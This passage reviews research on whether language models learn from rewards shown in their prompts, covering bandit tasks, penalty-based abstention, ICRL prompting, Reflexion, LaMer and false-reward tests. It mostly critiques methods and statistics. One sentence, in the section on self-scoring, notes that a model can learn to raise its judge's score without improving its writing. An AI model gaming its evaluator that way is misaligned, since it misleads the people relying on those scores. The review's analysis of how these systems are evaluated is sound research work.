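Of all the prompts the researchers tried on the three models, only the last GPT-4 prompt in the table succeeded. The best of many results may be partly luck, as with the 45-point Frogger game, but the researchers ran this prompt again for 40 games of 200 rounds. It had a suffix failure in 3% of them (about one game), compared with 12% (about five games) when they replaced the summary with the raw list. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The raw-list version also earned more in the median game, scoring 0.65 against 0.54 on a scale where 0 means always pressing a bad button and 1 means always pressing the best. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect steady exploration to bring higher rewards over longer games, which is plausible, but their claim that the summary was essential rests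 on a handful of games.

Besides averages, the summary format in *EVOLvE* (2024), a study of how to help language models explore, can include an exploration bonus for each option, calculated by an algorithm such as UCB. The model then only has to add two numbers for each option and choose the largest sum. This is useful engineering, but the software has done the learning instead of the model.

Summarizing rewards as averages also works only when the agent repeats its actions. An agent can press each of five buttons many times, but a coding agent may write a different program on every attempt and get one score for each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues see the same difficulty in contextual bandits, where the best option depends on a situation that changes from round to round. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested models on such problems. Given a record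 of past situations, actions and rewards, the models picked good actions on small problems but did worse on moderately sized ones. Reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning from the same provider, so GPT-4's results probably understate what later models can do with a raw list.

### Greedy choices after correct reasoning

Schmied and colleagues also measured how many of the buttons the Gemma 2 models tried over 50 rounds. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds and kept to the best one they had found. With twenty buttons, even the largest models left more than half untried.

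The simplest of the seven remedies compared was also the most effective, which was for the software to make the agent try every button once at the start. With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as UCB, and it improved more than it did with a summary of the history. The model chose well once the prompt contained a reward for every button, so its main weakness was in gathering information about rewards rather than using it.

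Frogger left open whether o3-mini's written reasons explained its moves. Schmied and colleagues could test the link between reasoning and choice more directly, because UCB gives a definite right answer in every round. They instructed the largest Gemma 2 model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each button, and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the same button as the real algorithm did, and 87% of it was correct. Yet even after correct reasoning, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

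Schmied and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap". By their definitions, the greedy choice and the optimal choice can differ only when the button with the highest value is one the agent has never pressed. So in the typical failure, the model worked out that it should try a new button but pressed a familiar one anyway. This is the same greediness seen in the earlier experiment, but here it persisted even when the model calculated correctly. It doesn't necessarily mean that models act against their reasoning in general. Still, judging an agent's use of rewards by its stated reasons can mislead experimenters, because a model can reason correctly about the rewards and then choose as if it had not.

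After Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 to imitate 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, its regret fell to about the level of UCB's. A network of this size can therefore use a list of rewards to make good choices, and the original model's failure came from its earlier training, not from a limit on what it can compute from the prompt.

### Verdicts in words

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, a paper they later revised, used feedback in words instead of numerical rewards. In one of their five tasks, the model reads a bank customer's message, such as "It declined my transfer", and chooses one of 77 categories. The next prompt includes the message, the model's choice and a sentence on whether it was right, with "Good job!" for a right choice and "You can do better!" for a wrong one. The prompt never gives the correct category after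 a mistake. The task is a contextual bandit because the best choice depends on the message and the model gets feedback only on the category it chose.

The simplest method, called Naive, puts all past attempts and verdicts in the prompt. Models did not learn effectively with it. Naive+ keeps only the attempts marked correct, and models learned well with it. A third method, Stochastic, also keeps only correct attempts but draws a new random sample of them for every message, including each with a probability of 10%. With Naive+ and Stochastic, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gained roughly 29 to 74 percentage points over their accuracy with no examples. Qwen's accuracy on the banking task rose from 6.2% to 72.2% with Stochastic.

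The wrong attempts did a lot of harm, perhaps because a negative verdict rules out only one of the 77 categories, whereas a positive verdict supplies a complete example of a message with its category. A model that copies its context may also repeat wrong pairings of message and category, which make up about 94 of the first 100 attempts in the prompt at an accuracy of 6.2%. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't learn from their mistakes without reasoning about them explicitly, and these models answered without written reasoning. A model that reasons might learn more from a negative verdict, although failure labels had only weak effects in later experiments with coding agents.

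Even with the mistakes removed, accuracy under Naive+ sometimes fell sharply and then recovered. Each Naive+ prompt is almost identical to the one before it, so any combination of examples that misleads the model stays in the prompt for many messages. Stochastic changes the combination every time. Monea and colleagues suggest that its smaller but more varied samples make it less sensitive to short-term fluctuations, and its accuracy did rise more steadily on the three tasks with the most categories.

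These gains show that the reward matters, but they don't show that the model reads it. In Naive+ and Stochastic, the software uses the reward to choose which attempts the model sees, so every attempt in the prompt carries the same positive verdict. A model that ignored the verdicts and copied the examples would also improve. Monea and colleagues compare this filtering to a classic training algorithm that makes no update after a reward of zero. The update rule given earlier behaves the same way when the baseline b is 0. None of their conditions keeps the filter but removes the verdicts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of showing them.

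Prompts that mix right and wrong attempts give better evidence that the models use the verdicts. With true verdicts, Stochastic learned from such prompts, though less than from correct attempts alone, and it still learned when 10% of the verdicts were false. When the researchers removed or inverted all the verdicts, they described the gains as negligible, although their detailed results show that Stochastic still improved somewhat. The model was probably using the verdicts and also learning something from the messages and categories themselves.

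### Meaningless and misleading names

Some of the improvement on the banking task could come from knowledge the model already had, since a category called "declined transfer" is easy to match to a message about a declined transfer. To rule this out, Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with arbitrary codes made up of the word "label" and a number. Knowledge about banking can't reveal which code belongs to which kind of message, so the model has to find the link by trial and error.

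Llama 3.1 8B managed this to a limited extent. On a task with 150 categories, its accuracy under Naive+ rose from 0.8%, roughly chance, to 27.6%. On two easier tasks, Llama and Qwen both passed 45%. Accuracy did not improve without verdicts, so familiarity with the messages can't explain the gain. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B struggled when it had to discover the codes by itself but did well once the prompt began with one correct example for each. The experiment shows that rewards can teach a model something new while its weights stay fixed. But because the software again filtered out the mistakes, it remains unclear how much the model learns from reading the verdicts.

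*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested more recent models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on options whose names either matched or contradicted their payouts. Misleading names raised regret. When Qwen3-32B read a full history of its rewards and the names implied an order, its regret on the ninth turn was 0.01 with helpful names and 1.00 with misleading ones. A summary of the history lowered the second figure to 0.79, so even stating the averages plainly did little to overcome the names. The near-zero regret with helpful names is not evidence that the model learned from its rewards, since a model could achieve it by following the names and ignoring the payouts.

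*Semantic Bandits* also found that models explored more when rewards were negative. An agent that only compared the average rewards of the options it had tried would behave the same whether those averages were all above or all below zero. One possible explanation is that the models treat an untried option as worth about zero, which makes it look better than an option that has lost them points and worse than one that has earned some. If so, a designer could change how much an agent explores by subtracting a constant from every reward it is shown.

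### Penalties announced in advance

In a bandit task, the agent has to discover the payoffs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead stated the payoffs in the prompt. The model could answer an exam question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned 0. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and had the model state its confidence in its answer.

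With confidence c and penalty λ, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10, and 99% for a penalty of 100. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. At that confidence, the model should answer if the penalty is 1, because the expected score is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34. It should abstain if the penalty is 10, because the expected score is 0.67 − 3.3 = −2.63.

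The ten models Wang and colleagues tested barely responded as the penalty rose. They still answered most questions, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to answer agreed with its stated confidence in only 26% of cases, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2's did so in 12%.

The standard instruction told the model to provide its "best answer", which might have encouraged it to answer whatever the penalty. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a version that told it to abstain if it wasn't confident enough. The results were almost the same, so an unclear instruction is unlikely to be the main cause.

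Having software decide whether to answer did help. The software compares the model's stated confidence with the threshold and abstains if the confidence is too low. Wang and colleagues divide scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties, and on this scale the rule would have raised GPT-5-mini's average from −0.537 to −0.087 at the high penalties. But abstaining from every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten models did even with the rule. The models were overconfident as well as unresponsive. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average.

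The paper describes models whose confidence reflects that they may be wrong, but that fail to act on it. This description fits GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, much better. GPT-5-mini's confidence there differed from its accuracy by about 9 points. Averaged over all penalties, following its own confidence would have raised its score from 0.252 to 0.320. The model did fail to use its confidence, but the gain it missed, 0.068, was less than half the 0.161 it missed on the harder exam.

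These prompts state a scoring rule but are not reward-aware, because Wang and colleagues never told the models whether their answers were right or how many points they had lost. A model that ignores the words "−100 for an incorrect answer" might become more cautious after being told it has lost 100 points, but their experiment did not test this.

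## Repeated attempts with a score after each one

*Reward Is Enough* makes the strongest case for showing an agent its rewards. Song and colleagues had language models attempt the same task dozens of times, and each new prompt included all earlier attempts with their scores. The models improved greatly on several tasks without any change to their weights.

### From one attempt to the next

Each score in the prompt carries the label "Reward", and every prompt after the first also contains an instruction on what to do with the earlier attempts. An exploration instruction tells the model to give an answer completely different from all the earlier ones. An exploitation instruction tells it to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. In the Preset version, the software alternates between the two instructions, and in the Autonomous version, the model chooses one in every round. The software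 keeps failed attempts in the prompt, whereas Monea and colleagues filtered them out in their most successful experiments.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A sample prompt for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 includes an attempt that starts with 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. Both steps have a reward of 3, the highest possible. The attempt then adds 6 and 4 to make 10, for a reward of 0. The rewards locate the mistake, because the first two steps were fine and multiplying 4 by 6 would have solved the puzzle. (The same puzzle is among the five solved examples in the task description, so the sample is presumably an illustration, not a test case.)

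### Results against other uses of many attempts

Song and colleagues call their procedure ICRL prompting, after in-context reinforcement learning, and compare it with three other methods. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine (2023) has the model criticise its own answer in words and rewrite it, without a reward. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model turn each reward into written advice for its next attempt.

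| Task and measure | Model | Source of the reward | Best-of-N | Self-Refine | Reflexion | ICRL prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, puzzles solved within 50 attempts | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 49% | 47% | 44% | 90% |
| ScienceWorld, best score out of 100 | GPT-4.1 mini | The simulator | 75 | 83 | 74 | 88 |
| AIME mathematics problems solved | Qwen3-32B | A separate reward model | not given | 43% | 33% | 47% |
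| HMMT mathematics problems solved | Qwen3-32B | A separate reward model | not given | 17% | 23% | 33% |

The table gives the results for Preset in the first two rows. Autonomous did nearly as well there, with 84% and 87.

The lead is largest in the Game of 24, where GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the 100 puzzles with a single ordinary attempt. If every attempt at every puzzle had an independent 6% chance of success, 50 attempts would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-N, which makes 50 independent attempts, solved 49%, so the model must have kept failing on the same puzzles. Any method that makes it try something new could help a lot, with or without scores. Telling GPT-4.1 to keep trying combinations within one long answer raised its success rate from 6% to 47%, close to the 49% from best-of-N.

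In ScienceWorld, the simulator gives points for completing predefined subgoals. ICRL prompting eventually led the other methods by about 20% when scored on the current attempt rather than the best so far. A sample prompt shows how rewards can mislead as well as help. The task was to change the state of water, and the agent earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water there, and 2 for switching on the stove in the kitchen. In its next attempt, it repeated the first two actions but tried to switch on the stove while still in the bathroom, so it finished with 69 points instead of 71. In Frogger, o3-mini similarly repeated a rewarded action in the wrong place.

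Song and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 100 four-paragraph passages, with each paragraph ending in a prescribed sentence. GPT-4.1 scored every draft from 1 to 10 for coherence, relative to a fixed reference paragraph. After 50 rounds, a separate automated judge compared the results in pairs. It preferred ICRL prompting to Reflexion 59% of the time, to one long reasoned answer 78%, to Self-Refine 86%, and to Best-of-N 94%. Over another 50 rounds, the coherence score kept rising under ICRL prompting, while under Self-Refine it levelled off and then fell.

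The advantage is smaller and less consistent on other models. With Qwen3-32B, Self-Refine won about 46% of the writing comparisons against ICRL prompting, and with Phi-4, a smaller open model, it won 52%. With Phi-4, ICRL prompting also did no better than tie with Reflexion on the two mathematics competitions. Qwen3-32B reasoning at length before answering is the closest of these models to current ones. In that setting, ICRL prompting scored 80% on AIME against Self-Refine's 83%, and tied with Reflexion at 60% on HMMT. Song and colleagues' own table contradicts their claim that ICRL prompting consistently beat both methods in all settings. Most of the mathematics scores are multiples of 3.33, as they would be with thirty problems, so ICRL prompting's lead over Self-Refine on AIME with Qwen3-32B in the table above is probably a single problem.

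### Removing the rewards

Song and colleagues ran five reduced versions of the procedure on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld to find out which part of the prompt caused the improvement. They plot the results as curves of the best score so far, without giving the numbers.

| Version | Rewards in the prompt | Earlier attempts | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | Shown | All | Explore or exploit | Among the best |
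| Exploitation only | Shown | All | Exploit | Among the best |
| No instruction | Shown | All | None | Not among the best |
| Short context | Shown | Last three | Explore or exploit | Lower |
| Zero rewards | All set to 0 | All | Explore or exploit | Lower |
| Exploration only | None | All | Explore | Significantly lower |

Setting every reward to 0, unlike hiding the rewards, gives the agent false information. A ScienceWorld agent that found the water would read that it had earned nothing for doing so. The lower scores suggest that the numbers influence the model, but they don't show that true rewards are better than no rewards. The model might do equally well with either and worse only when the rewards shown are false.

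The exploration-only version leaves out the rewards, but it also removes the instruction to improve on earlier attempts. By the fiftieth round, the model must avoid every step it has used in 49 attempts, including correct ones such as 9 + 10 = 19. The version's poor result rules out the explanation that ICRL prompting works only by generating many different answers, one of which happens to be good. But it can't separate the benefit of seeing rewards from the benefit of being allowed to build on earlier work. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to delete only the reward numbers and keep the instructions to explore and to improve, reworded to avoid mentioning rewards.

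Shortening the history to three attempts lowered performance, which Song and colleagues count as a sign of reinforcement learning. But a model that learns from examples would also do worse with fewer of them, and so would a model that follows the exploration instruction, because it would repeat old answers that it could no longer see. The exploitation-only result counts slightly against their account. They list balancing exploration and exploitation among the signs of reinforcement learning, yet the model did about as well when they never told it to explore.

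They also looked for an effect of rewards inside the network. They took five attempts at each of 100 writing tasks, labelled each attempt at random with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how strongly Qwen3-32B's attention heads responded. An attention head is a component that determines how much the network draws on each part of its input. Of the 2,048 heads examined, 597 gave significantly more or less weight to an attempt depending on its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among those 597 heads, 249 gave more weight to attempts labelled 10 and 348 gave more weight to attempts labelled 1. The labels clearly affect the network's attention, but that does not necessarily lead to better answers.

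### What a score can add

In the Game of 24 and the writing task, GPT-4.1 both produced the answers and scored them. Apart from chance, such a score depends only on the attempt, the scoring prompt and the model's weights, so it can't give the model any fact about the world that isn't already in one of those three.

A model's own score can still supply the result of a calculation that the model had not yet done. When 4 and 6 remain in the Game of 24, the scorer only has to work out whether two numbers can make 24, which is much easier than solving the puzzle from four numbers. Song and colleagues rely on the common hypothesis that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. They expect self-scoring to have a lower performance limit than outside feedback, presumably because a model can't correct mistakes that it also makes as a judge. A model can also learn to raise its judge's score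 without improving its writing. The Game of 24 result avoids this problem because an arithmetic program, whose results the model never saw, measured the final success rate. The writing result is less certain because the final judge was another language model.

In another test, the reward did contain outside information. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had it write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. ICRL prompting reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.46 for Reflexion, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can learn from a numerical score alone, because the model had never seen the real abstracts and only the reward depended on them.

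Recall does not penalise extra words, so a longer abstract full of terms common in the field can score higher without being closer to the original, and the description of the test mentions no length limit. If the model wrote longer abstracts because they earned higher rewards, it did learn from the rewards, but that is less impressive than learning what the paper contains. If the abstracts grew only because each built on the last, the rewards may have contributed nothing. Shuffling the rewards among the attempts would distinguish the two cases, but Song and colleagues do not report such a test here.

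### Numbers and written advice

Reflexion is based on the view that a score alone gives too little information about what went wrong. After each failed attempt, a language model reads the attempt and its score, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The acting model then reads the most recent pieces of advice, usually one to three, instead of the score.

Shinn and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Over 12 rounds, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without advice. Here, a rule triggered reflection if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions in an attempt.

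On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the agent's answers were checked against the correct ones and it retried only those it had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Agents that retried without advice solved none of the questions they had first failed. When the prompt already contained the relevant passages, Reflexion raised accuracy by 14 points. Shinn and colleagues also compared an agent that saw its most recent attempt with one that also received written advice, and the advice added 8 points. This comparison isolates the effect of the advice, but no version of the experiment removed the verdict of right or wrong.

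Song and colleagues instead favor numbers over words. They argue that written feedback is only as good as the model's understanding of the task, and that mistaken advice builds up in the prompt until performance collapses. In Frogger, o3-mini's score also fell after it read its own sensible but vague advice.

Their comparison varies more than the form of the feedback, though. The ICRL prompt in the Game of 24 contains every attempt in full, a reward for each step, and on alternate rounds an instruction to try something completely different. This instruction alone could help a great deal on puzzles where the model tends to repeat itself. In ScienceWorld, the Reflexion and Self-Refine agents also saw their rewards before writing their feedback, so the comparison there is between keeping the numbers and turning them into prose. The clearest advantage of numbers may be that they take less computation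 to produce, about a thousandth of what the written feedback took on the mathematics problems.

### Verdicts by majority vote

*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts with written feedback when nobody supplies the correct answers. Before answering a question, the model practises on similar questions from the same test. It answers each of them eight times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. The software responds to matching answers with "Well done! Your answer is correct." and tells the model that the others are wrong. The model then comments on its reasoning, and the software adds all of this to the prompt. After up to ten practice questions, the model answers the original question several times, and the majority answer is final.

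The weights stay fixed, so none of the gain comes from training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.9% to 18.8%, and on AMC, an easier competition, from 34.8% to 55.3%. Some of this gain comes from making many attempts. With a similar amount of generated text, Best-of-N with 16 attempts reached 43.4% on AMC, while TR-ICRL with a single practice question reached 53.0%. Reflexion scored higher, at 55.4%, though this is a lead of only two problems out of 83.

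The TR-ICRL paper attributes the success on hard problems to a "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct only 16.6% of the time, but 71.7% of the verdicts were right, because a wrong answer is correctly marked wrong whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is wrong too. The 71.7% figure overstates how informative the verdicts are. If about 8% of the answers are correct, as in the baseline, calling every answer wrong would be right 92% of the time and would teach the model nothing about which answers to prefer.

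A test with false verdicts also suggests that the verdicts were not the main reason for the improvement. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was mostly a little under 69% with false verdicts and 70 to 71.5% with the usual ones. If the benchmark was MATH500, as the figures suggest, the baseline was about 61%, so most of the gain remained with false verdicts. The gap was wider on medical questions, so the verdicts probably mattered more there. More context did not always help, as Qwen3-8B did worse on AMC after six or ten practice questions than with none.

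### Training an agent to learn from failure

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the agent's weights so that it would make better use of its earlier attempts. Their system, LaMer, gives an agent up to three attempts from the same starting position. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection, and the next prompt includes the failed attempt and the reflection. The reflection prompt includes a statement that the agent did not complete the task, but no number.

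The numerical reward, 10 for success and 0 for failure, acts through training. For an action in attempt n, LaMer replaces the usual return g⁽ⁿ⁾ with

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g⁽ᵐ⁾,

where the sum runs over every later attempt m and γ is normally 0.6. Suppose the agent fails its first attempt and succeeds on its second. Ignoring discounting within an attempt, ordinary training gives the actions of the first attempt a return of 0, while LaMer gives them 0.6 × 10 = 6. Training therefore reinforces failed attempts that led to a later success, for instance by revealing something useful. LaMer also trains the agent to write reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

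The experiments used Qwen3-4B and compared the results with those of GiGPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method that trains on separate attempts. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no memory | 6.8, 12.9 | 4.5, 8.6 | 1.4, 2.3 |
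| Untrained, Reflexion | 6.4, 12.1 | 5.5, 9.8 | 2.7, 3.5 |
| GiGPO, no memory | 41.6, 44.1 | 52.0, 55.1 | 73.4, 75.2 |
| GiGPO, memory added | not given, 47.9 | not given, 60.4 | not given, 74.0 |
| LaMer | 42.4, 55.9 | 44.1, 74.4 | 67.8, 89.1 |

Written reflections made almost no difference to the untrained model. Giving the GiGPO agent a memory of its attempts and reflections raised its score by 3.8 points in Sokoban and 5.3 in MineSweeper but lowered it by 1.2 in Webshop. LaMer scored 8 to 15 points higher than this agent. Since both could read the same kind of memory, the difference must come mostly from training. LaMer also seems to have learned more than the solutions to particular tasks. On two types of ALFWorld task absent from training, it solved 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

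Showing the verdict probably contributed little, because an agent that gets a second attempt only after failing could infer that it had failed. The attempt itself is often much more informative than the verdict. In MineSweeper, for example, the final board shows where the agent hit a mine, and the next attempt begins on the same board.

LaMer also qualifies Song and colleagues' case against written feedback. An agent trained with only its reflections in memory solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for one trained with only its past attempts in memory. In MineSweeper the figures were 80.5% and 69.5%. Written advice that misleads an untrained model can evidently become useful once the model has been rewarded in training for writing good advice.

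### More attempts without scores

These results leave open the simpler explanation that earlier attempts help even without scores in the prompt. A list of failed solutions in the Game of 24 shows the model what it has already tried. In ScienceWorld, the simulator's replies show which commands work and which rooms contain useful objects. In a mathematics problem, an old solution may contain a step worth keeping. Kwon and colleagues found that attempts without any reward field helped about as much as attempts with true rewards, on tasks that included ScienceWorld.

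This explanation fits the abstract-writing test least well. A model can't work out from its failed guesses alone which were closer to an abstract it has never seen. But the guesses could still help it cover more of the likely vocabulary if each new abstract kept the old terms and added others, and this would raise ROUGE-recall even if the model didn't use its scores.

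## False, random and missing rewards

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, ran an early test of false rewards and found that random rewards made an agent play worse. In a larger October 2026 study, Kwon and colleagues found that false rewards made little difference on coding problems and in ScienceWorld. They concluded that their agents improved by imitating earlier attempts, and that "reinforcement learning" is the wrong name for the process.

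### GPT-4o in three small games

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger had OpenAI's GPT-4o play three standard test games in October 2024. In Blackjack, the agent wins or loses 1 point a hand. Frozen Lake is a four-by-four grid with holes, and the agent earns 1 point for reaching the far corner and nothing otherwise. In Taxi, the agent has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a given place. It loses 1 point for most moves and 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and it earns 20 for a delivery.

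The prompt explained these rules. The agent then played 100 practice games, and the positions, actions and rewards from all of them stayed in the prompt for 100 test games. In another version, the software replaced each reward with one picked at random from the game's possible rewards. In the "no history" version, the agent saw no earlier games, but it still saw its rewards in the current game.

| Practice history in the prompt | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
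|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
| Random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| No history | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |

True rewards beat random ones in all three games. In Blackjack, the gap is 0.32 points a hand, with a standard error of about 0.13. Even perfect play loses slightly in the long run in this version of the game, so an average of 0.20 must owe something to lucky cards, and the real gap is probably smaller. (The paper's text also gives −0.09 and −0.7 for the agent without history, where its table has −0.07.)

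The gap in Frozen Lake is too large to be explained by luck in the test games, but the two agents' histories differed in more than their rewards. The agent with random rewards never reached the far corner during practice, so its history contained no successful route to copy. The agent with true rewards took about 30 games to find one, and until then every reward it saw was 0. Random rewards would have given a point for about half of all steps, including steps into a hole. The result may therefore show that random rewards keep an agent on a bad route, rather than that true rewards help it learn a good one. A version with the full history and no rewards would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

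In Taxi, no agent delivered a passenger in the test games, and each used all 100 moves. The scores imply that the agent with no history spent about 52 of those moves on illegal pickups and drop-offs, compared with 66 for the agent with true rewards and 79 for the agent with random rewards. An agent that drove around without attempting any pickups or drop-offs would have scored −100. The true-reward history presumably contained many illegal pickups, each followed by a reward of −10, yet the agent that saw it made more of them than the agent with no history.

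### Four versions of the reward

Kwon and colleagues started from tasks on which earlier attempts do help. They used 40 problems each from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python exercises, and 40 tasks from ScienceWorld. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It made 50 attempts at each coding problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and the researchers repeated the procedure three times. Once the agent had made more than ten attempts at a coding problem, each prompt showed ten of them, picked at random.

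The prompts gave true, flipped, random or no rewards. A baseline agent made every attempt from an empty context. With true rewards, the agent did clearly better than the baseline on all three sets of tasks. With flipped rewards, it still did much better than the baseline, and its curve was closer to the true-reward curve than to the baseline, though slightly lower on the coding problems. The curves for random and missing rewards followed the true-reward curve closely.

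Kwon and colleagues also compared final scores under true rewards with those under random and missing rewards, task by task. The table gives the average advantage of true rewards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Coding scores run from 0 to 1, and final ScienceWorld scores span about 80 points.

| Tasks | Advantage over random rewards | Advantage over missing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |
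| MBPP+ | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| HumanEval+ | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |

All six intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with true rewards making no difference, but also with a useful gain. On HumanEval+, true rewards could raise the pass rate by as much as 13 percentage points over missing ones. Kwon and colleagues rightly describe the results as indistinguishable rather than as proof of no effect. They don't report the same test for flipped rewards, which would have been the most informative, because flipped rewards should do more harm than random ones to an agent that follows its rewards.

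In ScienceWorld, the agent did about equally well with true and flipped numerical rewards. When the researchers replaced the numbers with the four verbal grades from "failure" to "success", it did worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. Flipping the numbers may therefore have had little effect partly because a number such as 23 is hard to interpret in a long prompt.

Rewards can evidently also help the software choose which attempts to show, even if the agent makes little use of them when good and bad attempts appear together. On both coding collections, the agent did better when the prompt contained its highest-scoring attempts than when it contained its lowest-scoring ones. This matches the earlier bandit experiments in which models learned best after the software had removed their mistakes.

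### The same attempts with different rewards

Kwon and colleagues also ran a fixed-context test on the coding problems, so that the reward versions could not build up different histories of attempts. For each problem, they had the model make five attempts without any history, then put the same five attempts in every prompt and changed only the rewards. Each score was an average over fifteen new answers.

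The test covered six models and 30 problems from each collection, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. A pair counted as reward-sensitive if the model's score with true rewards beat the baseline and its scores with both random and flipped rewards. If the score with true rewards beat the baseline but not both of the other scores, the pair counted as improving regardless of reward.

| Model | No improvement | Improved regardless of reward | Reward-sensitive |
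|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| All | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 147 improving pairs were reward-sensitive. That is fewer than chance alone would produce, so the low count is not strong evidence against the reward. If the rewards had no effect and no scores were tied, the true-reward score would be the highest of the three in a third of all pairs. Its share should be higher among improving pairs, because a true-reward score that is high by luck is more likely to beat both the baseline and the other two scores. Chance should therefore have produced at least 49 reward-sensitive pairs.

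The explanation is probably that many scores were tied, since nothing else in the study suggests that true rewards made the answers worse. If a model solves an easy exercise every time after seeing five attempts, it scores 1 whether the rewards are true, random or flipped, and the pair counts as improving in all three cases. Such a pair can't show an effect of the reward, because the score is already at its maximum.

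The count could reflect very different effects, depending on how many pairs were tied. If 105 of the 147 pairs were tied and the reward made no difference in the other 42, true rewards would come out best in about 14 of those by chance. The count would be the same if 133 pairs were tied and true rewards won all of the remaining 14. The average score under each reward, or the number of ties, would have been more informative.

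Rewards also can't help a model choose among attempts that all scored the same. For example, if all five programs failed every test, the true rewards are all 0 and the flipped rewards are all 1. Kwon and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

When they applied the same classification to the accumulating experiment, the reward-sensitive share was higher, reaching half of the improving tasks on MBPP+. That is more than the third expected by chance if there were no ties, but with at most 40 tasks it is only weak evidence of an effect.

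### How much the reward changes copying

To see what the model does with each past attempt, Kwon and colleagues measured how much likelier it becomes to write a program once that program is in the prompt. For a program τ\* among the ten attempts in a memory M, they calculated

ΔLOO(τ\*) = log π(τ\* | q, M) − log π(τ\* | q, M without τ\*),

where q is the problem, π is the model's probability of writing the program, and both logarithms are averages per token. "LOO" stands for "leave one out". A value of 0 means that showing the program made no difference to the chance of writing it again. A value of 0.416 means that each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average.

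They also counted actual copies in 500 generated answers per condition. A program counted as a copy if its structure matched the original, ignoring superficial differences such as spacing. All of these measurements come from Qwen3.5-9B. The table covers the worst and best of the ten attempts.

| Prompt | ΔLOO, worst | ΔLOO, best | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
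| Ten attempts, no rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Reward of the tracked attempt flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, tracked attempt last | 0.466 | 0.239 | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, short written thought first | 0.434 | 0.162 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

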